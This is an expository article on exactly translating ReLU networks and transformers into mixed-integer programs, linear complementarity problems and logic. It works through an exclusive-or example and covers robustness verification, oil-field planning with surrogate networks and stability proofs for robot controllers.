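# Exact translations of neural networks into classical mathematical objects

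## What is an exact translation of a neural network?

An exact translation of a neural network is a second mathematical object that gives the same output as the network on every input in a stated set. It can be an optimisation problem, a decision tree, a logic formula or a circuit of additions and multiplications. People make such translations because networks are hard to reason about. Running a network shows only what it does on the inputs tried, and there are usually far too many inputs to try them all. Optimisation and logic have decades of theory and software for answering questions about all inputs at once, and a translation lets people apply that software to the network.

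Exact translation dates back to the first mathematical model of a neuron. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) assumed that a neuron either fires or does not at any moment, so its firing can stand for a proposition that is true or false. They proved that every net without loops corresponds to an expression built from "or", "and", "and not" and a time delay, and that every such expression has a net that behaves as it describes. Modern networks pass real numbers between neurons instead of all-or-none signals, so translating them into logic is harder and often comes with restrictions.

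### Neurons, layers and training

A neuron in a modern network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and another number called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function called the activation function. The most common choice in the literature on exact translation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU neuron is "on" when its output is positive and "off" when its output is zero.

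Neurons that receive the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Without the activation function, a network would reduce to a single linear formula plus a constant, however many layers it had (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025, *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*).

Engineers usually train a network rather than choose its weights and biases by hand. A training algorithm compares the network's outputs with known correct outputs for a set of examples and adjusts the weights and biases in many small steps to reduce the error. These values no longer change after training, so the trained network is a fixed function, which a translation has to reproduce.

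ReLU networks are convenient to translate because each neuron outputs either its weighted sum, when it is on, or zero, when it is off. The activation pattern for an input is the list of which neurons are on. With the pattern fixed, each ReLU either leaves its input unchanged or replaces it with zero, so the whole network reduces to one linear formula plus a constant. The inputs that share a pattern form a flat-sided region, and the network as a whole is piecewise linear, meaning that its graph consists of many flat pieces joined at their edges.

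### A network small enough to compute by hand

Consider the "exclusive or" of two inputs, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. Minsky and Papert showed in 1969 that a single threshold neuron cannot compute it. Such a neuron draws one straight line through the plane and answers 1 on one side and 0 on the other, and no line separates the points (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1). Three ReLU neurons in two layers are enough. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the following solution, which they take from an earlier textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues:

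z1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

z2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = ReLU(z1 − 2·z2)

This example network has weights 1, 1, 1, 1 in the first layer and 1, −2 in the second, and its only non-zero bias is the −1 in z2. The table shows its computation at the four corners of the unit square and at one point between two corners.

| Input (x1, x2) | z1 | z2 | y | Neurons that are on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
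| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | z1, y |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | z1, y |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | z1, z2 |
| (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | z1, z2, y |

At the corners of the unit square, the network outputs the exclusive-or of its inputs. The first layer sends (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the same point, z1 = 1 and z2 = 0, so a single neuron can then separate them from (0, 0) and (1, 1). The network also outputs 0.5 at (0.5, 1), where exclusive-or is not defined.

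### What a transformer adds

Several parts of the transformer, the architecture used by large language models, are not piecewise linear. A transformer represents each token (a word or a piece of one) by a list of numbers. Tokens interact in the attention layers but not in the feed-forward layers between them (*The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, 2025). An attention layer scores how relevant each token is to each other token, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and outputs weighted sums of the tokens' values. The conversion uses the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Exponentials curve everywhere, so softmax has no linear pieces. Attention would not be piecewise linear even without softmax, because it multiplies the values by the two quantities behind each score, and all three depend on the input. Lai, Lim and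 Liu (2024) showed in *Attention is a smoothed cubic spline* that attention with ReLU in place of softmax is piecewise cubic. Normalisation layers, which keep the numbers in a steady range, divide a token's list by a measure of its spread. According to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025), the result always lies on an ellipsoid. A linear formula sends a straight segment to a straight segment or a single point, and the surface of an ellipsoid contains no straight segments, so normalisation cannot be linear on any piece where its output varies. Feed-forward layers also often use smooth functions instead of ReLU, and Golden (2025) lists those used in Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*.

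One can always replace a curved function with a chain of short straight pieces and translate the result. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) allows for this, but notes that the tree then only approximates the original network and that the number of pieces may grow significantly. The tree would still be an exact translation of the straightened network.

### Exact on which inputs?

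The scope of a translation is the set of inputs and the kind of arithmetic for which it is exact. Two exact translations of the same network can differ greatly in scope.

The widest scope is all real inputs. The example network has a translation of this kind that fits on one line. Write s for x1 + x2; then

y = max(0, min(s, 2 − s)).

The output is zero up to s = 0, rises to 1 at s = 1, falls back to zero at s = 2 and stays there. The formula and the network agree for every pair of real numbers. Many translations instead restrict the inputs to a bounded box, as does the mixed-integer program in *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (2026). That program is a list of constraints rather than a step-by-step computation. It has "the same output" as the network because, once the input is fixed, the constraints allow only one output value, the network's.

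A narrower scope is binary inputs, where every input is 0 or 1. On this scope, the logic formula "x1 or x2, but not both" is an exact translation of the example network, but it gives no value at (0.5, 1). Formulas that agree on binary inputs can differ on other inputs. The polynomial x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 matches the network at all four corners of the square and along its edges, including at (0.5, 1). But at the centre, (0.5, 0.5), the polynomial gives 0.5 and the network gives 1, so checking only the boundary would miss the difference.

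The narrowest translations hold for a single input. Golden's method takes one prompt and computes a matrix for each token, such that multiplying each token's list of numbers by its matrix and adding the results reproduces the language model's output. It works on models as large as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The method freezes the nonlinear parts of the model at the values they take for that prompt. For example, the smooth activation function Swish is x multiplied by 1/(1 + e^(−x)). At x = 1 the second factor is about 0.73, so the linear map 0.73·x gives the right answer there. At x = 2 the same map gives 1.46, while Swish gives 1.76. Golden therefore says that the matrices hold only for the prompt itself, not for nearby inputs, and every new prompt needs new ones. In a ReLU network, one formula can hold for many inputs. The example network follows the formula 2 − x1 − x2 at (0.5,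 1) and at every other input where all three neurons are on.

The scope of an exact translation includes the arithmetic it assumes, because computers round numbers. Golden's matrices reproduce the model's output exactly in real arithmetic, but with a relative error of about one part in a million when the computer stores numbers in 32 bits, and about one part in a thousand in 16 bits. Rounding can even change an activation pattern. If the example network receives x1 = 1 and x2 = 10^(−17), the sum slightly exceeds 1 in real arithmetic and z2 is on, but in 64-bit arithmetic the sum rounds to exactly 1 and z2 is off. The effect on the output is negligible here, but a proof about the real-number network does not automatically apply to the program that runs.

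### Four tests for a translation

An exact translation is not necessarily useful. Its usefulness also depends on its scope, its size, the questions it lets us answer, and whether its parts mean anything to a reader.

Size is how long the translation is compared with the network. Some translations grow in proportion to the network, while others grow exponentially. Even a short translation may be hard to use. *Scalable Solution of the Stochastic Multi-path Traveling Salesman Problem via Neural Networks* (2026) embeds a ReLU network in a larger route-planning problem by adding a small, fixed number of variables and constraints for each neuron. This translation grows only in proportion to the network, but according to the paper, a large network can still substantially increase the time needed to solve the problem.

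The next test therefore asks what one can find out from the translation at reasonable cost. Computer scientists sort such questions into classes:

- P contains the yes-or-no questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input.
- NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, such as "does this logic formula come out true for some choice of its variables?"
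- #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the corresponding counting questions, such as "for how many choices does it come out true?"

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and #P-hard if the same holds for every problem in #P. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, since the count shows whether there are any. Deciding whether any input in a given box pushes a network's output above 1 is an existence problem, and an input that does so is itself the proof. Finding how many binary inputs give an output of 1 is a counting problem, and the answer for the example network is two. Both problems are trivial with three neurons, but many such problems are hard for networks in general, and rewriting the network does not by itself make them easier.

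"Hard" here describes the worst case as problems grow, and nobody has proved that NP-hard problems lack polynomial-time algorithms. A stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, says that the standard logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported in *Computational Complexity*. The announcement changes little for anyone checking an actual network. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm that attains the main bound is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes any input a computer could store.

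The last test, meaning, separates a guarantee from an explanation. A guarantee is a proved statement about every input in the scope, and it holds even if nobody understands the proof. An explanation tells readers how the network arrives at its output, in terms they can follow. The example network allows both. It is guaranteed that the output never exceeds 1 for any real inputs, because s and 2 − s add up to 2, so the smaller of them is at most 1. An explanation of its behaviour at the corners is that z1 counts the inputs that are 1, z2 is nonzero only when both are 1, and the output neuron subtracts z2 twice to cancel that case. In a network with a million neurons, one usually comes without the other. Software may prove a bound from a million constraints that no person will read, while a linear map for one prompt may be readable but guarantee nothing about the next prompt.

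McCulloch and Pitts wrote of their own translation that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". They thought learning depended on lasting physical changes in the nervous system. Their formal nets could match the effects of learning without resembling its mechanism, and the logical conclusions would still hold.

### The families of translation

For ReLU networks, the most widely used target is the mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. In the translation, a 0-or-1 variable records whether a neuron is on. Another target, the linear complementarity problem, has no whole-number variables. The task is to find two lists of non-negative numbers such that one list is a linear function of the other plus a constant, and at least one of the two numbers in each position is zero.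 A ReLU network can also be translated into a list of its linear pieces, with a formula for each region, or into a decision tree that finds the right formula through a series of yes-or-no tests on the input. If the inputs are binary, the target can be a logic formula or a tractable circuit, which is a logic circuit restricted in form so that certain questions about it can be answered in polynomial time.

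Transformers need to be translated into other kinds of mathematical object. One line of work matches them with formal logics, automata (abstract machines that read a sequence symbol by symbol) and small programming languages, often after changing the model. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) explains that the exponentials in softmax make attention difficult to analyse, and describes an alternative called "hard" attention, in which only the highest-scoring positions count. Arithmetic circuits instead represent the computation a machine can carry out, as additions, multiplications and table lookups over whole numbers or a finite number system.

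## How does a network become a mixed-integer linear program?

Most of a ReLU network already fits the form of a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), because each neuron's weighted sum is linear in the previous layer's outputs. Only the ReLU, max(0, x), does not fit, because it bends at zero. The program handles the bend with a 0-or-1 variable for each neuron, which records which side of zero the weighted sum is on.

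### One ReLU as four inequalities

Let x be a neuron's weighted sum, including the bias, and let y be its output. Suppose that l ≤ x ≤ u for every input in the scope, where l is negative and u is positive. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode the neuron with a binary variable a, which is 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

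y ≥ 0

y ≥ x

y ≤ u·a

y ≤ x − l·(1 − a)

To see why these force y = max(0, x), take the two values of a in turn.

- If a = 0, then y ≤ u·a becomes y ≤ 0, and together with y ≥ 0 this leaves only y = 0. The inequality y ≥ x now admits only sums with x ≤ 0. The last inequality reads 0 ≤ x − l, which is always true because l is a lower bound.
- If a = 1, then y ≤ x − l·(1 − a) becomes y ≤ x, and together with y ≥ x this leaves only y = x. The inequality y ≥ 0 now admits only sums with x ≥ 0, and y ≤ u is always true.

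So a must be 0 when the sum x is negative and 1 when x is positive, and the output y is correct in both cases. When x is zero, a can take either value, but y is still zero.

Optimisers call this a "big-M" encoding, after the large constant M that textbooks use to switch a constraint off. Here l and u replace M, and they must be valid bounds. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) states this condition explicitly in its proof that the encoding and the ReLU are equivalent. If u is set to 0.5 for a neuron whose sum can reach 1, then at x = 1 the constraints require both y ≥ 1 and y ≤ 0.5. The program has no solution there, so a solver would wrongly report that no such input exists. Bounds that are too wide keep the encoding exact but make it slower to solve.

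Encoding a whole network means writing these constraints for every neuron, with each layer's outputs as variables in the next layer's sums. Each ReLU needs at most one binary variable. Convolutions, average pooling and skip connections are linear, so they need none. For a neuron that outputs the largest of several values, Tjeng and colleagues use one binary variable per value and require exactly one of these variables to be 1.

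### Bounds, and neurons that need no binary variable

If u ≤ 0, the neuron is off for every input in the scope, so the program can set y = 0. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU never changes the sum, so the program can set y = x. Neurons of both kinds are called stable and need no binary variable. Better bounds can therefore make the program smaller as well as easier to solve.

Of the ways to find bounds, interval arithmetic takes the least computation. It starts from the range of each input and goes through the network layer by layer, adding up the largest and smallest values that each weighted term could take. The bounds are often loose because the method ignores dependencies between neurons, as *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) points out.

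In the example network, interval arithmetic gives bounds that are wider than necessary. Let both inputs range over the unit square, and let s = x1 + x2, as before. The sum entering z1 is s, which lies in [0, 2], so z1 is stable and equals s. The sum entering z2 is s − 1, which lies in [−1, 1], so z2 needs a binary variable a. The last neuron receives z1 − 2·z2. Since z1 lies in [0, 2] and z2 in [0, 1], interval arithmetic puts this sum in [−2, 2]. The sum cannot reach −2, because that would require z1 = 0 and z2 = 1 at the same time, and z1 is zero only at (0, 0), where z2 is also zero.

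A tighter method uses the linear relaxation, which is the same program with each binary variable allowed to take any value between 0 and 1. Without whole-number variables, it is an ordinary linear program, and these are much easier to solve. The relaxation of one ReLU no longer fixes y. The two upper limits, u·a and x − l·(1 − a), meet when a = (x − l)/(u − l), so y can lie anywhere between max(0, x) and

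u·(x − l)/(u − l).

On a graph, these points fill the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). For z2, with l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line is s/2. The sum entering the last neuron, s − 2·z2, is therefore at least s − 2·(s/2) = 0. It is at most s − 2·max(0, s − 1). This upper bound equals the smaller of s and 2 − s, which never exceeds 1, so the relaxation gives the true range, [0, 1].

| Neuron | Weighted sum | Interval bounds | Bounds from the relaxation | Binary variable |
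|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | x1 + x2 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | none |
| z2 | x1 + x2 − 1 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | a |
| y | z1 − 2·z2 | [−2, 2] | [0, 1] | none |

The last neuron turns out to be stable, and the exact translation of the network on the unit square needs one binary variable:

y = s − 2·z2, where s = x1 + x2

0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1

z2 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ s − 1, z2 ≤ a, z2 ≤ s − a

a is 0 or 1

Tightening bounds this way takes up to two linear programs per neuron, one for each end of the range. Tjeng and colleagues save time by starting with interval arithmetic and solving a linear program only if the sign of the sum is still undetermined. Solvers today also combine fast and slow methods, according to *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026).

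### Branch and bound

The largest output of the example network on the unit square is 1, and the solver needs to solve only one linear program to find it. With a relaxed, y can be at most 1, as the bounds have already shown. The point s = 1, z2 = 0, a = 0 reaches that value, and because a is a whole number there, the point is also a solution of the exact program.

If the solver had kept the interval bounds [−2, 2] for the last neuron, that neuron would need its own binary variable, c. Its relaxation would allow outputs up to (p + 2)/2, where p is the neuron's weighted sum. Since p can reach 1, the relaxation gives a maximum of 1.5, with c = 0.75. No input produces 1.5, and because c must be 0 or 1, the solver has to split the problem in two. The output is 0 when c = 0, and it equals p, which is at most 1, when c = 1. The maximum is again 1, but the solver has to solve three linear programs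 to find it.

This procedure is called branch and bound. The solver picks a binary variable with a fractional value, fixes it to 0 in one subproblem and to 1 in another, and solves the relaxation of each. When maximising, it discards any subproblem whose relaxation has a maximum no higher than the best feasible value found so far, and it stops when no subproblems are left. The loose bounds slowed the solver because they raised the relaxation's maximum. In a large network, this can prevent the solver from discarding a huge number of subproblems that contain no better solution. With n unstable neurons there are up to 2^n combinations of binary values to consider, and the problem is NP-hard in general.

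Fixing every binary variable selects one activation pattern and leaves an ordinary linear program. *Optimizing Objective Functions from Trained ReLU Neural Networks via Sampling* (Perakis and Tsiourvas, 2022) uses this when the full program is too slow to solve. The algorithm picks a random input, runs the network to find its activation pattern, and solves the linear program for that pattern. It repeats this many times and keeps the best solution. This can find a high output and give a solver a starting point, but a finite number of samples does not prove that no higher output exists.

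### A tighter relaxation of each neuron

Even with the best values of l and u, the big-M relaxation can be loose, because its constraints depend on the inputs only through their weighted sum. At the corner (1, 0), the example network has z2 = 0 and outputs 1. Because s = 1 there, the relaxation also allows z2 = 0.5, which would make the output 0.

Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, found the tightest possible relaxation of a single ReLU that has one binary variable and no other extra variables. Suppose the neuron has inputs xi between Li and Ui, weights wi and bias b. If the weights are positive, the formulation requires, for every subset I of the inputs,

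y ≤ Σ(i in I) wi·(xi − Li·(1 − a)) + (b + Σ(i not in I) wi·Ui)·a

For a negative weight, Li and Ui swap places. The empty subset gives y ≤ u·a, and the subset of all inputs gives the other big-M upper limit. Every other subset adds a new inequality. For z2 in the example network, the new inequalities are z2 ≤ x1 and z2 ≤ x2. At (1, 0), z2 ≤ x2 forces z2 = 0, which makes the relaxation exact there. At (0.5, 0.5), the relaxation still allows z2 = 0.5, although the true value is 0. No linear relaxation can avoid this, because the point (0.5, 0.5) with z2 = 0.5 lies halfway between two points on the neuron's true graph, z2 = 0 at (0, 0) and z2 = 1 at (1, 1).

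A neuron with 100 inputs has 2^100 such inequalities, too many to write down. The solver instead starts with the big-M encoding, solves the relaxation, and searches for an inequality that the solution violates. The search treats each input separately, so its running time grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. For each input, it compares the term for being in I with the term for being outside I and takes the smaller. At (1, 0) with a = 0.5, the first input contributes 1 or 0.5, and the second contributes 0 or 0.5. Taking the smaller of each and adding the bias term, −0.5, gives z2 ≤ 0. The relaxation's value of 0.5 violates this inequality, so the solver adds it and solves the relaxation again.

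Anderson and colleagues tested the method on a network with 692 ReLUs that classifies handwritten digits. They asked whether changing each pixel by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could make a chosen wrong digit score higher than the right one. Across 100 such questions, the average time fell from 1,233 seconds with the ordinary big-M encoding to 174 seconds with the new inequalities. With the ordinary encoding, 79 of the questions were still unsolved after half an hour. Retraining the network with a penalty on large weights had a larger effect, cutting the average time from 435 seconds to 9. It also raised the share of ReLUs that could be shown to be stable from bounds alone from 28% to 73%.

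The gain was less decisive on a larger network with about 3,600 ReLUs. In a shorter version of the paper, the new inequalities improved the relaxation's bound by 15% in 8 seconds, while the solver's own methods took 613 seconds to improve it by 18%. But proving robustness required a bound below zero, and the bound had only fallen from 302 to 255. The formulation is the tightest possible for each neuron alone, but the relaxation of the whole network can still be loose. According to Huchette and colleagues, a similarly direct description of the full network would need a separate case for each activation pattern. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) notes that the big-M encoding remains popular because it is simple.

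### Asking whether a network is robust

The digit experiment is an example of verification, which means proving that a network has some property on every input in a given set, or finding a counterexample. The property most often checked is robustness to small changes in the input. Such changes can make a network misclassify an image, and the changed image is then called an adversarial example.

To search for an adversarial example, one takes an image with a known label and writes constraints for the allowed changes, for instance that no pixel changes by more than ε. One then adds the encoded network and a constraint that some wrong label scores higher than the right one. The final softmax, which has no linear pieces, can be left out because it does not change the order of the scores. Any solution the solver finds is an adversarial example, and anyone can check it by running the network. If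 the solver reports that the program is infeasible, no allowed change makes a wrong label score higher than the right one.

We can ask the same question about the example network. An output of at least 0.5 counts as a 1, and we start from the input (0, 1), where the output is 1. If each input may move by at most 0.2 within the unit square, s stays between 0.8 and 1.2. The sum entering z2 then lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and the relaxation already shows that y ≥ 0.8. Adding the constraint y < 0.5 makes the program infeasible, so the answer is safe. If each input may move by up to 0.6, the solver can return (0, 0.4), where the output is 0.4. The largest allowed change for which the answer is safe is 0.5.

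An infeasible program proves nothing about other images, larger changes, or other kinds of change, such as rotation. The proof also assumes that both the solver and the network use exact arithmetic.

The MILP approach gives a complete verifier, which always proves the property or finds a counterexample, given enough time and exact arithmetic. Tjeng and colleagues limited solving to 1,200 seconds per image and obtained the results below. Their largest network was several orders of magnitude larger than any a complete verifier had handled before. These figures are now dated, and newer verifiers also use other methods.

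| Images and network | ReLUs | Largest change per pixel | Mean time per image | Images settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, two hidden layers | 400 | 0.1 | 3.7 s | 100% |
| Digits, one hidden layer | 500 | 0.1 | 312 s | 83.6% |
| Digits, small convolutional, trained to be provably robust | 4,804 | 0.1 | 3.5 s | 100% |
| Digits, small convolutional, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 0.1 | 136 s | 97.0% |
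| Digits, large convolutional | 48,064 | 0.1 | 46 s | 99.99% |
| Colour photographs, residual | 107,496 | 8/255 | 15 s | 99.7% |

The settled photographs in the last row include the 72.9% that the network misclassified before anyone changed a pixel. The verifier proved robustness for only 22.4% of all the photographs.

The number of ReLUs does not determine the time. The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but the one trained to be provably robust had an average of 121 ReLUs that could not be shown to be stable from the bounds, while the other had 546. Good bounds were essential to the speed. On the provably robust network, replacing l and u with a single constant M in both directions raised the mean time from 3.5 seconds to 4,598 seconds. With the good bounds, the solver explored no branches for at least half of the images.

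Exact answers also showed failures that ordinary testing had missed. For one network that classifies digits, with changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, a standard gradient-based attack found adversarial examples for 39.2% of the test images, while the true share was 49.0%. Relying on the attack alone would have overstated the network's robustness by almost ten percentage points.

### Putting a network inside a planning problem

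The other main use of the encoding is to let a network stand in for something that is hard to describe with equations. Engineers train the network on measurements or simulations, then add it to a larger optimisation problem. For example, *Sparse Neural Approximations for Bilevel Adversarial Problems in Power Grids* (2025) uses the big-M encoding this way in a problem about power grids.

In *ReLU networks as surrogate models in mixed-integer linear programs* (2019), Grimstad and Andersson planned production at an offshore oil field with eight wells. They trained one network per well to predict its oil flow from pressure, and two more to predict the pressure drop in the pipes leading up to the platform. The networks matched a physical simulator with an average error below 1%. The complete program had 536 binary variables, 16 of which represented the choice of where to send the oil from each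 well.

With interval bounds, the solver found the best plan within an hour but could not prove in that time that it was the best. With the tightest possible bounds, it did both in 20 seconds, although computing those bounds took another 613 seconds. A version with deeper networks was harder, even though it had the same number of binary variables. With interval bounds, the solver found no workable plan within an hour. With the tightest bounds, it solved the problem in 5 seconds, but the bounds took almost three hours to compute. Computing them can still be worthwhile for a company that solves similar problems repeatedly, because it can reuse the bounds as long as they remain valid.

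Grimstad and Andersson concluded that the method is unsuitable for networks with thousands of hidden neurons, yet it has been used to verify a network with more than 100,000 ReLUs. That verification was feasible largely because a robustness question covers only a tiny box around one image, where most neurons are stable. A planning problem has to cover the full range of operating conditions, so far more neurons can switch on or off.

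The translation is exact only with respect to the network, so the solver finds the plan with the best predicted outcome, which may not be the best plan for the oil field. Huchette and colleagues warn of the "optimizer's curse", in which a network can be accurate on average but badly wrong at the point the optimiser picks. Maximising the network's predictions tends to favour points where the network overestimates the outcome.

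### The binary variables are the neurons again

In the example program, a = 1 means that z2 is on. At the corners of the square, we can interpret this as "both inputs are 1", but that interpretation comes from looking at the weights, not from translating the network into a program.

For a real network, a solution consists of an input and its activation pattern, the same pattern that running the network on that input would produce. A proof that no solution exists is a tree of cases, each of which fixes some neurons on or off and ends with a linear program that rules the case out. In the large convolutional digit network, the bounds left about 312 neurons per image that could still be either on or off. A proof that splits on some of them may establish that a picture of a 7 is still classified as a 7 under every allowed change, but it does not identify which strokes the network uses to recognise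 a 7 or what any of those neurons detects.

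## What does writing a network as a complementarity problem add?

The mixed-integer program needs valid bounds for every neuron and a 0-or-1 variable for each neuron that can switch. A linear complementarity problem (LCP) needs neither, because it describes each neuron by two non-negative numbers, at least one of which must be zero.

### One ReLU as three conditions

Let x be a neuron's weighted sum and y its output. The conditions are

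y ≥ 0

y − x ≥ 0

y·(y − x) = 0

The last condition leaves two candidates, y = 0 and y = x. If x is negative, y = x violates the first condition, so y = 0. If x is positive, y = 0 violates the second, so y = x. If x is zero, both candidates are 0. The only solution is therefore y = max(0, x). The conditions place no bounds on x, so the translation is exact for all real inputs.

Aydinoglu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Stability Analysis of Complementarity Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, combine these conditions for a whole network. They collect the neurons' outputs in a list λ and the differences y − x in a list w. Each weighted sum is linear in the network's input and the outputs of earlier neurons, so the conditions become

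w = F·λ + q, λ ≥ 0, w ≥ 0, and λi·wi = 0 for every neuron i.

The matrix F holds the weights between neurons with their signs reversed, plus a 1 for each neuron's own output. The vector q holds the contributions of the input and the biases. For the example network, with λ = (z1, z2, y) and s = x1 + x2, the equations are

w1 = z1 − s

w2 = z2 − s + 1

w3 = −z1 + 2·z2 + y

The rows of F are therefore (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (−1, 2, 1), and q = (−s, 1 − s, 0).

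For the input (0.5, 0), s = 0.5 and the first equation is w1 = z1 − 0.5. Since z1 = 0 would make w1 negative, w1 must be zero and z1 = 0.5. The second equation is w2 = z2 + 0.5, which is positive for any allowed z2, so z2 = 0. The third is then w3 = y − 0.5, which gives y = 0.5.

This method, forward substitution, works for every feedforward network because each neuron depends only on earlier ones. F is therefore lower triangular (all entries above the diagonal are zero), with ones on the diagonal. The general theory of LCPs also guarantees a single solution. According to *Two Choices are Enough for P-LCPs, USOs, and Colorful Tangents* (2024), an LCP has exactly one solution for every q if and only if its matrix is a P-matrix, a square matrix whose principal minors are all positive. A principal minor is the determinant of what remains after deleting any set of rows and the matching columns.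 Deleting matching rows and columns of F leaves another lower triangular matrix with ones on the diagonal, which has determinant 1, so F is a P-matrix.

Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026) point out in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* that forward substitution is the forward pass, the calculation that runs the network. For a single known input, the LCP therefore adds nothing. If the input is unknown, choosing which number in each pair is zero means choosing an activation pattern, and n neurons still allow up to 2^n of them. The LCP helps when the network is combined with other things already written as LCPs.

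### Controllers for robots that touch things

When a robot's foot meets the floor, the contact force cannot be negative and neither can the gap between foot and floor. At least one of them is zero, because the floor pushes only on a foot that touches it. Roboticists therefore already model contact with complementarity conditions. A linear complementarity system describes how the robot's state v, such as its positions and velocities, changes from one time step to the next:

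next v = A·v + D·λ + d

w = E·v + F·λ + c, with λ ≥ 0, w ≥ 0 and λi·wi = 0 for every i

When a ReLU network controls the robot, Aydinoglu and colleagues put the neurons' outputs in λ alongside the contact forces. The controller and the physics then form one larger complementarity system, so existing methods for contact problems apply to both together.

One such method proves stability, meaning that the robot returns to a chosen resting state after a disturbance. The proof uses a Lyapunov function V, which resembles energy: it is zero at the resting state, positive elsewhere, and falls at every step. For a small example, suppose that a single number v would halve at each step, and that a one-neuron controller also subtracts λ = ReLU(v). The next state is 0.5·v − λ. With V = v², the decrease in one step is

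v² − (0.5·v − λ)² = 0.75·v² + (v·λ − λ²).

The complementarity condition λ·(λ − v) = 0 makes the bracket vanish, so V falls by exactly 0.75·v². Without this condition, the decrease in V could be negative, for example at v = 0 and λ = 1. The same proof covers both positive and negative v.

For larger systems, software searches for V. Aydinoglu and colleagues let V be any quadratic function of v and λ. λ follows a different linear formula in each linear region, so V can be a different quadratic in each one without anyone having to list the regions. The unknowns are the coefficients of V and the multipliers that set how much of each complementarity condition to add. The requirement that V falls becomes a linear matrix inequality, which means that a symmetric matrix whose entries depend linearly on the unknowns must have no negative eigenvalues. The problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck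 in a local optimum.

They tested the method on four simulated systems, with networks trained to imitate controllers that solve an optimisation problem at each step.

| System | State variables | Contact variables | What the proof establishes | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass pushed along a line | 2 | 0 | return to the resting state | 1.1 s |
| Cart balancing a pole between soft walls | 4 | 2 | return from every starting state | 1.7 s |
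| Box sliding with friction | 2 | 3 | convergence to a region around the target | 1.6 s |
| Five carts with soft springs between them | 5 | 4 | convergence to a region around the targets | 2.1 s |

The controllers for the mass, the pole and the carts had 20 neurons each. For the pole, a linear controller that works without walls fails to stabilise the system from some starting states when there are walls. The friction model allows several contact forces for the same state, so its matrix is not a P-matrix, but the proof covers every motion the model permits. Because the box can stick before it reaches its target, the proof only establishes convergence to a region. For the five carts, no quadratic function of the state alone passed the test, but one that also used λ did.

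Memory limits the size of the networks the method can handle. The solver took 195 seconds with 60 neurons. With 100 neurons it took 1,365 seconds and needed a computer with 16 GB of memory, and with 140 neurons that computer ran out of memory.

Passing the test proves stability, but a stable system can still fail it. The system may have a valid V that is not quadratic in v and λ, or the multipliers may be too restricted to prove that V falls. An exact test would be hard to build because deciding stability is NP-hard in general, even for a controller with one neuron, as Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) note.

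They use the same three conditions for each ReLU but allow V and the multipliers to be polynomials of higher degree. The solver proves that an expression is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. Earlier work of this kind handled networks of up to several hundred neurons. Detailleur and colleagues also extend the exact description to a smooth activation function,

y = x/2 + √(c + x²/4), with c > 0,

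which satisfies y·(y − x) = c. Setting c to zero gives the ReLU, and a positive c rounds off its corner. The common smooth functions softplus and tanh satisfy no polynomial equation, so this method can only enclose them between bounds.

A stability proof that covers only a region of states must also show that the system never leaves that region. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025), by Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, considers a state v that doubles at every step, which is unstable. Yet the function V = (v² − 4)²/5 falls at every step that starts from a nonzero v between −0.5 and 0.5. When v goes from 0.25 to 0.5, for instance, V goes from 3.10 to 2.81. V has a peak at the resting state, v = 0, so it falls as the state moves away from rest.

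### Networks with loops

An equilibrium network lets neurons feed back into one another and defines their outputs as a solution of

λ = ReLU(W·λ + U·x + b),

where x is now the list of inputs. Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, describe this as the limit of infinitely many identical layers that each receive the input again. It is an LCP with F = I − W, where I is the identity matrix. F need not be triangular, so forward substitution may not work, and there may be no solution or several.

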